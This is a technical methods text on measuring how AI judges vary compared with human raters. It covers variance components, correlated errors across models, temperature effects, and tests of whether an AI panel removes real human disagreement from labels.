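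The Rasch model is seriously limited for studying what an AI judge removes, though, because it has no term for a judge's particular view of a particular comment. This item-by-judge interaction appears only as poor fit, which analysts in the Rasch tradition treat as a reason to examine the judges or the questions, not to change the model. In one analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol add terms for each combination of judge and question. These terms can reveal that a particular AI model's ratings on the violence question are unusually strict, but not that two camps disagree about the same comment.

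A developer who has repeat labels and an uneven rating scale can combine the approaches by fitting a mixed model with thresholds and a random item-by-judge interaction. Like the logistic model, this model fixes the latent noise, so its components are in units of that noise. With four or five hand-picked AI judges and no repeat labels, the Rasch model makes more sense, because each judge's severity is worth knowing individually and the data can't separate the interaction from noise.

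## Measuring how AI judges vary

To estimate variance components for AI judges, a developer first has to decide what counts as a new occasion and what counts as a new judge. The distinction is obvious with people but not with AI judges, because an AI judge is a model together with its prompt and settings, so strictly speaking, rewording the prompt creates a new judge.

| Source of variation in AI labels | Closest human equivalent | Where the match fails |
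|---|---|---|
| Another call with nothing changed | The same person labels the item again | The model doesn't remember, learn or get tired between calls, and the developer sets how much its answers vary |
| Another wording of the prompt | Reworded instructions | A person who finds the wording odd can ask what it means |
| The two responses in the other order | The same change | A person may remember the pair from last time |
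| A new version of the model | A person whose standards drift | Every label can shift on the same day, and the provider may withdraw the old version |
| Another model | Another person | There is no population of models to sample from, and the models learned from much of the same text |

Repeated calls to an AI judge avoid a problem with asking a person the same question repeatedly, which is that people can remember and repeat their earlier answers, inflating the estimate of persistent disagreement. But twenty calls in one afternoon are more like asking a person twenty times in the same moment than on twenty different days, so they miss the effects of later changes, such as a model update.

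A developer can easily mistake one source of variation for another. Suppose all 21 calls about the dying father put response A first, and the AI judge picks A every time. If it would pick B whenever B came first, its occasion noise is zero in either order, and its verdict for A reflects only position. Since there are only two orders, the developer can run both on every item instead of sampling them, as Lee and colleagues did, and report how often the labels conflict.

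### Fixed or random models

Judges are a random facet if the developer wants to generalize to other judges who might have labeled the same items, and a fixed facet if the claim covers only the judges in the study. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work out what fixing the judges does to the error of an average score. They take a panel of $K_{tot}$ models as given and define each judge's offset as the difference between its average score and the panel's, so the offsets sum to zero. If a developer uses *K* of those judges, picked at random, the offsets add this much variance to the average score:

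$$\frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{tot}-K}{K_{tot}-1}$$

Here σ²ᵧ is the variance of the offsets. The second factor falls to zero when the developer uses the whole panel.

In their data, five models scored the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to the 80 two-part questions in the MT-Bench benchmark. The judges' average scores ranged from 5.99 to 8.39 out of 10, and their offsets from the panel's average had a variance of 0.947. The typical error in estimating the panel's average is therefore 0.97 points with one randomly chosen judge, 0.60 with the average of two, and zero with all five. But if the five are a random sample of the models that someone might have used, their average still has a standard error of about 0.49 points.

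The zero applies to the claim that this panel gives the answers 7.1 out of 10, and the 0.49 applies to the claim that AI judges in general do. Neither figure accounts for biases that all five models share, which, as Zhu and colleagues point out, are hidden in the panel's average.

The broader claim is hard to justify because developers don't choose judges at random. They choose models that are accurate, cheap or already in use. For this reason, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats models as fixed, and items and prompt wordings as random. Its confidence intervals still include a term for differences between models, so when the target is only the panel at hand, they contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of 95%. In practice, whether differences between models stay in the error term matters more than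 whether models are called fixed or random.

A developer with one judge in production can reasonably treat it as fixed, as long as the developer specifies the model, version and prompt in any claim about it. Claiming that AI judges in general vary less than people requires treating the judge as a random facet, and three or four popular models are weak evidence for that claim. With so few models, the best a developer can do is report each model's results separately, repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn, and treat the spread as a rough guide to what another model might do.

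### Repeated calls

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 questions, each with two good answers. Each model compared the two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, was at its default of 1. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and differences between calls on the same question accounted for the other 44.7%.

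In the comparisons, an average of 13.6% of calls departed from the model's most common verdict on that question. Two calls disagree with each other more often than this. For example, if 14% of calls on a question depart, two random calls disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The models never changed their verdict on about three questions in ten, but on 28% of questions more than a fifth of calls departed. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers from call to call, so some of these changes may come from position bias rather than noise.

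Yagubyan interprets the 55.3% as real differences in quality, but that figure would also include anything the two models consistently overrate, since repeating a call doesn't remove a consistent bias. The 44.7% depends heavily on the choice of answers. Both answers to a question were usually good, with average scores above 9, so there was little variance between items.

*LLM Judges as Raters* used a much wider range of items. Twelve models each scored the same 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and at a temperature of 0.7. The study's author fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Merging the small components for essay topics into the essay rows gives this division:

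| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 14,552 | 60% |
| Judges (severity) | 4,048 | 17% |
| Essay by judge | 3,716 | 15% |
| Repeated calls | 1,877 | 8% |

Noise between calls is 8% of the variance in the essay data here and 45% in Yagubyan's data on answers, but these percentages greatly overstate how much steadier the models were on the essays. The standard deviation between calls was about 4% of the scale's length for the essays and 7% for the answers. The essays also differed more from each other than the answers did, with standard deviations of about 12% and 7% of the scale. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it exaggerates both differences. The essay sample was also chosen to cover the whole range of human scores, which makes the variance between essays larger than it would be in a random sample.

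The essay-by-judge component is twice as large as the noise between calls. So if each of these models scored an essay many times, about two-thirds of the variance in their disagreement about that essay, beyond differences in general severity, would remain. A developer who averaged three calls to one model would reduce only the smallest component in the table.

Some judges are much less consistent when they choose between two responses. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each compare two chatbots' MT-Bench conversations three times, with ties allowed. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha across its runs was 0.56, compared with 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B.

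### Rewording the prompt

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) took judge prompts from published evaluation methods and used a language model to write four paraphrases of each. The study ran all five versions on five models at a temperature close to zero. Five identical runs of one prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.89. Across the five wordings, average kappa was 0.40 in the paper's results table but 0.24 in its text. Agreement was highest on whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied (0.69) and lowest on the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26).

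Subasic and colleagues also tested the reworded instructions on people. Ten freelancers rated 650 examples, with at least three people rating each one, and their kappa was 0.80. That is impressive because differences between people, as well as between wordings, could lower agreement. Agreement was lower on the other reported measures, at 0.71 for average pairwise kappa and 0.63 for Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa also depends on how evenly the labels are spread, so a difference in kappa between two sets of ratings may not come entirely from the judges.

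The paraphrases also may not ask for the same thing. In one pair, the first prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and the second whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A careful person could say yes to the first and no to the second. Human reviewers rated the pairs of prompts as highly equivalent, at 76 out of 100 on average, but some pairs may still differ in meaning, and where they do, a changed label isn't an error.

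Yagubyan also found that a second wording of the prompt changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 combinations of model and question. With 20 calls per prompt and some questions close to an even split, a few of those five could have changed by chance.

### Changing the model version

An update can change an AI judge's standards overnight, whereas a person's may drift over a year of labeling. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the Brazilian essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 did, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than 4.5, a shift of 13% of the scale. The scores in the other three pairs shifted by +125, −71 and −19 points. By comparison, the two trained people who scored each essay in an English dataset differed by about 1% of the scale on average. The direction varied even within one family of models, so the effect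 of one update doesn't predict the effect of the next. Changes in how the hosting platform ran the models may account for part of these shifts, but they would affect a developer in the same way.

If a developer switches to a new version of the judge halfway through collecting ratings, later responses will score higher or lower even if their quality is the same. Comparisons between two responses are less affected, because a stricter judge marks down both. But they can still change if the new version favors different responses, and an average score may not show this.

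The remedy is for the developer to rescore a fixed set of items after every update. In the essay data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest shift took about 100. The developer has to save the old scores before the update because the old version may not be available afterwards, as happened when the platform cut off access to Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study.

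### Which source matters most

Messing measured most of these sources in one experiment, using AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a model's responses are safe. Three AI judges labeled 141 responses as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the prompt, with repeated calls and different temperatures. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the interaction between response and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%. Wording alone and repeated calls each accounted for less than 0.5%.

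This doesn't contradict Subasic and colleagues, because the percentages refer to different things. Messing divides up the variance of the benchmark's average score, not of single labels. If a new wording changes ten verdicts from safe to unsafe and ten others from unsafe to safe, the average stays the same. Averaging over 141 items also removes nearly all the noise between calls, although Messing notes that this noise is large for any one item.

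The same applies to the item-by-judge interaction, which matters most for studying lost disagreement. The formula for the average score divides the judge component by the number of judges, but it divides the interaction by the number of judges times the number of items. Undoing that extra division by the 141 items makes the interaction about 50 times as large as the judge component in a single label. So these three judges call nearly the same share of responses unsafe, but they often disagree about which ones.

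The effect of prompt wording also depends on the task. About 94% of the AILuminate labels were "safe", which leaves few verdicts for a new wording to change. Messing also required all wordings to keep the same rubric and answer format. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, one wording broke that rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the models' answers were often cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%. Prompts can therefore appear to matter very little or a great deal, depending on which wordings a researcher allows. Brennan's investigator faced a similar choice in deciding who counts as an acceptable rater.

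For a benchmark's average score, money is better spent on several judges than on repeated calls. Messing calculates that using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single pass. Adding the remaining wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. These reductions come from averaging out differences among the judges, so they don't remove what the judges have in common.

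### Why nine models can count as two

Suppose each of *k* judges is equally likely to make an error, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. If the errors of one judge have variance *v*, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\frac{v}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With *n* independent judges, it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

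$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0, the effective number of judges equals the actual number. If ρ is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge, as do 21 identical calls to the same model. For values in between, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models labeled 1,000 items from each of three language inference datasets, and 100 people had also labeled each item. A label counted as an error if it differed from the human majority's. On the first dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas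 independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On a set of preference pairs called RewardBench, the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

Using models from different companies hardly helped. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

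The nine models count as only two votes partly because some items are hard for everyone, which alone makes errors correlate. For a human comparison, Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pooled human labels. These draws were independent by construction but counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. A fair benchmark for nine models on the first dataset is therefore between five and six votes, well above the models' two. The pooled labels don't identify who gave them, so this comparison can't show how much real people would persistently disagree.

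Newer and better models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, were worth 3.5 independent votes on RewardBench. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. Each made only about 30 errors, so the estimate is rough (the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68).

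Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of the eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. When the effective number is low, agreement among the judges deserves less weight. A developer who only wants correct answers may still do best with a few accurate models that make the same mistakes.

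On preference items, an "error" may be a matter of taste. If all three models answer that the father should be told and the reference label differs, the formula counts three correlated errors, even though the models may share a view that 60% of people also hold. The effective number is low in either case, so it doesn't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared opinion.

### Counting votes against the human split

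For anyone who wants to preserve disagreement, the target should be the whole division of human labels and not the majority. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show that the answer to their title depends on this choice. For each item they compare the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did, and add up the squared differences. They then ask how many randomly drawn people would, on average, come equally close to the full human distribution. If *h* stands for the human shares on an item, the expected squared error with *m* people is

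$$\frac{1-\sum h^2}{m}$$

With the 60–40 split over the father, one random person has an expected error of 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48, and five people together have an expected error of 0.48/5 = 0.096. A panel of AI judges that unanimously picks A has an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which makes it equivalent to 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 people on this item, whether it has three members or 32. A panel that split 19 to 13 would match the human division almost exactly and be equivalent to far more than 32 people.

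Li and colleagues ran 32 models on the same three inference datasets and compared three ways of counting:

| What the count measures | First dataset | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the majority label | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Distance from the human split | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Variety among the models' departures from the human split | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The first row is close to Kohli's result even though the panel is more than three times as large. The target in the second row is the split among people's labels. A vote for the minority label always counts as an error in the first row, but in the second it can bring the panel's split closer to people's when they disagree on an item. If new models resemble the existing ones, doubling the panel to 64 would add at most about 0.12 to any figure in the second row.

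The third row measures in how many different directions the models depart from the people. A panel can score high on this measure of variety because its members are wrong in many different ways. On the first dataset, the most varied panels also came closest to the human split, but on the third, variety and closeness to the human split were only weakly related, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.42. The second row is the better measure of whether a panel can stand in for divided human opinion. By that measure, another panel of 32 models was equivalent to only 1.5 people on a separate set of 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

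Choosing panel members carefully helps somewhat. The most accurate models tend to duplicate each other, and replacing one or two of them with less accurate models raised the third measure by 25% to 56% while slightly improving accuracy. Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

Reordering the answer options is a weaker way to get variety. The models changed some of their labels, but in 86 of 91 model-dataset combinations, their answers stayed more similar to the rest of the panel's than they would have if the same number of labels had changed at random.

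### What a temperature of zero does

Many developers set the temperature to zero so that an AI judge gives the same verdict every time. At this setting, the model takes the most probable next word at each step instead of drawing one at random. If it gives response A a 55% chance and B a 45% chance, ordinary sampling produces A on 55% of calls, while a temperature of zero produces A on practically every call. The probabilities are still close, but the labels no longer show this. Messing notes that at a temperature of zero, a model that reasons before answering may also commit early to one line of reasoning and miss conclusions that other runs would have reached.

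In the essay data, setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between calls, depending on the model. Each judge's average score moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Sonnet 4.6, which had scored the essays 189 points below the human reference, therefore stayed about as severe but became more consistent. Temperature also had little effect on the errors that models share. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes at a temperature of zero and 2.17 at 0.5.

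Haldar and Hockenmaier compared AI judges' verdicts with human labels of whether a summary is faithful to its source. With random sampling turned off, all three models were about as accurate as in a single ordinary run and less accurate than the majority verdict from three runs. For Llama 3.1, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 58.4% without sampling, 59.1% for a single run and 61.4% for the majority verdict. The gains from taking a majority are small, but they show that the variation between runs contained information that is lost in a single fixed verdict.

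Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical verdicts either. In Yagubyan's data, doing so reduced the share of calls that departed from the usual verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request, though position bias could account for part of it if the order of the answers still varied.

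A developer who runs an AI judge at a temperature of zero in production can still measure the variation that this setting hides. The developer can make repeated calls at an ordinary temperature on a random sample of items, with the answers in both orders and the prompt worded in several ways. An AI judge's occasion noise depends partly on the temperature the developer chooses, whereas a study can only measure a person's, so developers should report the test temperature with any estimate.

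## Testing what the replacement removed

Developers usually decide whether an AI judge can replace people by measuring how often it agrees with them, but this measure favors judges that remove disagreement. Suppose again that 60% of people pick A on the question about the father. An AI judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that picks A on 60% of calls and B on 40%, as people do, agrees with a randomly chosen person 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The second judge gets the lower score even though its label on this item is as good as one from another randomly chosen person.

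If a share *p* of people picks the majority answer, a judge that always gives that answer will agree with a randomly chosen person more often than a judge that reproduces the split. The difference is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when people split 75 to 25. Comparing the judges with the majority label widens the gap. On the question about the father, the first judge matches the label 100% of the time and the second 60%. The same problem affects ratings. In the earlier rating example, two people's ratings correlated at 0.42, but a judge that always gave each item's average human rating would correlate with each person's ratings at 0.65.

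An agreement score rewards an AI judge as much for removing a minority's considered view as for removing mistakes. This doesn't matter if the question has one right answer, because a judge that makes fewer mistakes than a typical person should score higher.

### What replacement tests accept

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, which compares an AI judge with each human judge in turn. It is designed for samples of 50 to 100 items that at least three people have labeled. For each comparison, the test leaves out one person and counts how many of the others agree with the AI judge on each item and how many agree with the person left out. Whichever has more agreement gets credit for the item, and both get credit for a tie. The AI judge beats that person if its rate of credit is significantly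 higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the lower cost of AI labels. If it beats at least half the people, the developer can justify using the AI judge.

Suppose a large group splits 60–40 on every item, so that leaving out one person never changes the majority. A judge that always sides with the majority gets credit on every item, and the person left out gets credit on 60%. If the judge instead reproduces the split, it and the person left out each get credit on 76% of items. Calderon and colleagues recommend ranking AI judges by their average rate of credit, which would put the judge that always sides with the majority above the one that preserves the disagreement. Their paper includes an optional adaptation for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter.

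The alt-test also needs the same people to label many of the same items, which excludes most crowdsourced data. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the AI judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the test rules out a fall in alpha larger than a margin, by default a tenth of the human disagreement (one minus alpha).

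If people split 80–20 on every item and A and B are equally often the majority choice, the human alpha is 0.36. Adding a judge that reproduces the split leaves alpha at 0.36, while adding one that always sides with the majority raises it to 0.52. With enough items both judges pass, and the one that always sides with the majority again ranks higher because adding it gives the higher alpha.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge this. They designed the test for developers who need one label per item, and it seems to work well for that purpose. On images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 cases and raised alpha in 49 of those 71. On MultiPref, the preference dataset in which Zhang and colleagues found so many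 divergent pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33. The model could have done that by making fewer random errors than people or by siding with the majority on matters of taste.

A stricter variant of the test also fails judges that raise alpha by more than the margin. It would catch the majority judge in the 80–20 example, but it needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, it passed judges that were exactly as noisy as the simulated people only 52% of the time.

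Even this variant checks only the amount of disagreement. Suppose people are unanimous on half the items and split 60–40 on the rest, so two people disagree 24% of the time on average. An AI judge that always takes the majority side on the divided items and makes mistakes on 8% of the unanimous ones also disagrees with people 24% of the time. Its alpha matches theirs, although it has removed all the real disagreement and added errors on items where people agreed.

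### Three comparisons

For a better test, people and AI judges need to label the same items more than once, with the same instructions and answer options. In a hypothetical study, 50 people and ten AI judges, each a different model, label 200 pairs of responses twice. The table shows the people's results and two possible results for the AI judges. The last two columns use the earlier formulas for labels coded +1 and −1.

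| | Two judges disagree | One judge contradicts an earlier label | Occasion noise | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| AI panel X | 24% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| AI panel Y | 8% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The developer should compare the occasion noise of the AI and human judges, measuring the AI judges' noise at the temperature that will produce the real labels. Both AI panels have 70% less occasion noise than people. This is usually a gain, though some of the human noise may come from people who are torn between two values.

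Panel X has as much persistent disagreement as the people, while panel Y has almost 90% less. The disagreement missing from panel Y may have consisted of stable mistakes, so someone should read the pairs on which the people persistently disagreed and panel Y didn't.

A developer who plans to use a single AI judge doesn't need to measure its persistent disagreement, which is zero by definition. The whole 0.36 disappears, so the developer only needs to find out how much of it was worth keeping. A single judge at a high temperature might still pick A on 60% of calls and so reproduce the human split, but its answers would vary at random instead of reflecting two groups with consistent views. That is good enough for a developer who needs only the size of each group, but not for one who needs to know which views go together.

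Panel X may disagree as much as people do but on different items. To test this, the developer can calculate how often pairs of people disagree on each item, do the same for pairs of AI judges, and correlate the two rates across items. Having few labels per item makes the rates noisy and lowers the correlation, so the developer also needs a benchmark, such as the correlation between the disagreement rates of two random halves of the 50 people. If the two halves correlate at 0.8 and the AI judges correlate with people at 0.2, most of the AI judges' disagreement has little to do with what divides people.

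The developer also needs to check whether the AI judges favour one group of people, because ten AI judges can disagree on the same items that people do and still nearly always side with the same group. The developer can use half the items to sort people into groups with similar preferences, then use the other half to check which group each AI judge sides with when the groups differ. Using separate items keeps chance patterns from defining the groups and then seeming to confirm them. The developer can also group people by background, such as age or religion.

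Omar and colleagues tried a version of this with DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. Four AI judges passed the ordinary test against the whole pool. When the researchers ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx judges, and one also failed in two other groups. These failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model, a few could be due to chance. But in simulations with two camps of unequal size, AI judges that followed the larger camp readily passed the ordinary test, while those that followed the smaller camp rarely did.

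### Parallel G studies of people and AI judges

The closest real data come from writing assessment. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, two trained people and seven AI models scored 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. Half the texts were stories based on pictures and half were email replies. With two tasks of each type and two judges, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI judges.

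The published variance components show why. Treating each text as an item and adding up the components that belong together gives:

| Component | Stories, people | Stories, AI | Emails, people | Emails, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Severity, overall and by task | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Text by judge, including noise | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

The AI judges differed from one another about particular texts roughly three times as much as the human judges did. So the common observation that AI verdicts vary less than human ones may apply to repeated calls to one model but not to a panel of different models.

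This doesn't mean the AI judges preserved human differences. The people were trained examiners with a scoring guide, so most of the extra variation is probably error, and some of it may come from including models as old as ChatGPT-3.5. The human components also rest on only two judges. The analysis uses one score per judge for each text, so the last row of the table combines persistent disagreement with occasion noise. The same limitation applies to *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which calculates reliability separately for people and AI judges, and for female and male raters, from tables with one score per judge and item.

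Kishore runs parallel G studies on simulated ratings of requests written by learners of English. The coefficient is 0.69 for one human label and 0.74 for one AI label, but the error variance is almost the same, 0.391 for people and 0.386 for AI. The difference in coefficients comes from the item variance, which is 0.87 for people and 1.09 for AI, partly because Kishore built a preference for longer texts into every simulated model.

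Ordinary checks miss this preference. The average AI rating correlates with the average human rating at 0.88, and AI judges agree with individual people slightly better than people agree with each other. Kishore finds the bias by subtracting the human average from the AI average for each text and relating the difference to length. This difference rises by 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for every standard deviation of extra length. A developer should run this check too, because the three comparisons above would miss such a bias.

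Shared departures from human judgment also appear in real data. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings were more strongly related to each other than to those of trained observers. Hardy and Kim then measured each rating's error against how much the teacher's students later learned, and split the variance of this error by lesson, aspect, model and prompt. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of it, so averaging over models and prompts would have left most of the error. Some of the difference between the models and the observers may have arisen because the observers watched videos of the lessons, while the models had only transcripts.

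### Whether models disagree about the same things as people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, present evidence that AI judges keep some of the pattern of human disagreement. They took classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text mentions gun control or uses emotive rhetoric, from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models each labeled 100 texts per task using the same written rules. For every text, they calculated how often two labels drawn at random from the 13 models would differ.

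| | People unanimous | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as often on texts that divided people. If their variation were random, it would be about the same in both columns. Most models also changed their labels more often on the divisive texts when the researchers altered the prompt slightly.

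Nakamura and colleagues also report that the models agreed less with a third person when the other two people disagreed with each other. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the models' rate of agreement with the third person fell from 0.89 to 0.66. This result is weaker evidence, because the third person's label is harder to predict on a text that divides people, so a judge that always gave the majority answer would show a similar drop.

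The models seem to have disagreed less than people mainly on the tasks where people disagreed most. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, in the tasks with lower agreement, two people disagreed on about 25% of texts and two models on about 15%. In the tasks with higher agreement, the figures were about 13% for people and 12% for models.

It is also unclear how much of the human disagreement in these tasks concerned values. Nakamura and colleagues attribute it to ambiguous texts and rules. Clearer rules wouldn't normally resolve a moral disagreement, yet when the three people clarified the rules for one task, agreement among them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Writing the new rules themselves may have helped them agree, but agreement between people and most of the recent models rose too.

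The result was very different for fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models without that training. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories and chose the better one overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. Five AI judge configurations, built from three open models, rated the same stories on the five qualities. Across these qualities, people chose the reasoning model's story in 58.0% of votes. When the AI configurations gave the two stories different scores, they scored the reasoning model's story higher in 87.4% to 98.8% of comparisons.

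The readers and the combined AI judge disagreed most when comparing stories by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with stories by DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. The readers preferred R1's story overall in only 42.9% of pairs, while the combined judge preferred it in 95%. The researchers had built the combined judge from configurations chosen because their scores correlated well with average human ratings of an older set of stories. The quality gaps were larger in that set, so the high correlation showed little about how the judge would handle close pairs.

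Two readers judging the same pair of stories agreed only 53.9% of the time, barely more than chance, which could reflect either real disagreement or guessing. No reader judged the same pair twice, so their consistency can't be checked directly. The researchers argue that the disagreement had structure, since most readers' overall choices closely matched their choices on at least one of the five qualities. But readers made all six choices about a pair on the same occasion, so someone with a vague liking for one story could have marked it higher on everything.

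The readers' overall rates provide better evidence. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If all seven had shared the average rate of 55.2%, chance would have moved each reader's rate by only about 6 points over 60 pairs. So at least some readers had lasting preferences for one kind of story. The AI judges all leaned strongly the same way and didn't reproduce that range.

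Converting the AI scores into choices exaggerates the contrast, though. The AI judges rated each story separately from 1 to 5, and the higher score won, however small the difference. R1 led V3 by an average of only 0.21 points but won 95% of the time. The conversion therefore removed some of the variation. The developer can avoid this by keeping the ratings, but the AI judges would still share a preference, which was partly related to shorter sentences.

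The two studies can both be right. In the political science tasks, people and models worked from the same written rules, and both were uncertain about the same borderline texts. Readers of fiction had no rule for whether clarity matters more than emotional force, and they seem to have weighed such qualities differently from one another. An AI judge that applies one set of weights to every story removes that difference. Preference datasets contain both kinds of item, so the reassuring result for unclear instructions may not hold for matters of taste.

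### What forced choices hide

Human labels can also mislead a comparison before any AI judge is involved. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace the variation in human ratings to three sources. People interpret an item differently, they make errors, and they have to pick one answer when they think several are reasonable. In the model, each person has a stable *response set*, meaning all the answers that person would consistently accept after careful thought. The observed labels then follow from

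$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

where θ\* gives the share of people with each stable response set. *E* contains the probabilities that an error turns one response set into another, *F* contains the probabilities of picking each answer from a given set, and *O* is the resulting distribution of single answers.

Suppose 40% of people think a comment can only be called harmless, and 60% think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels. If everyone in the larger group picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, the labels are unanimous. An AI judge that accepts only "not toxic" then matches every human label, while one that accepts both labels but picks "toxic" when forced to choose matches none. Yet if the developer wants to hide comments for which at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label, the second judge gives the right answer.

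*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version of the paper, shows that this can affect which judge a developer selects. Across nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, selecting a judge by its agreement with forced choices gave results that were, in the worst case, 31% worse than selecting it with response sets. Response sets let people and AI judges mark every answer they consider reasonable, which goes further than the "neither" option described earlier.

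The three sources don't match the variance components one to one. For example, someone who accepts both answers but always picks "not toxic" can add to persistent disagreement, just as a consistent misreading does. Guerdan and colleagues assume that everyone has the same error probabilities on a given item, so their model doesn't cover cases like the pharmacist's.

### From components to a diagnosis

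The table applies when people and AI judges have labeled the same items more than once.

| What the comparison shows | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| AI judges have less occasion noise, and people had little persistent disagreement | The replacement removed mostly random error. If many people contradicted themselves, ask some of them whether they were torn or had no preference |
| AI judges have less occasion noise and as much persistent disagreement as people, on the same items and with leanings like those of the human groups | The panel removed random error and kept much of the human disagreement |
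| AI judges have much less persistent disagreement than people | The replacement removed lasting differences. Reading the items and the judges' reasons can show whether these were values, habits or mistakes |
| One AI judge reproduces the human split through varying calls, while people rarely change their answers | The labels keep the size of each camp but lose the link between a person and a view |
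| AI judges disagree as much as people or more, but on other items | The AI variation comes from the models and can't stand in for human disagreement |
| AI judges disagree on the right items but nearly all side with one human group | The panel registers that an item is contested but under-represents the other groups |
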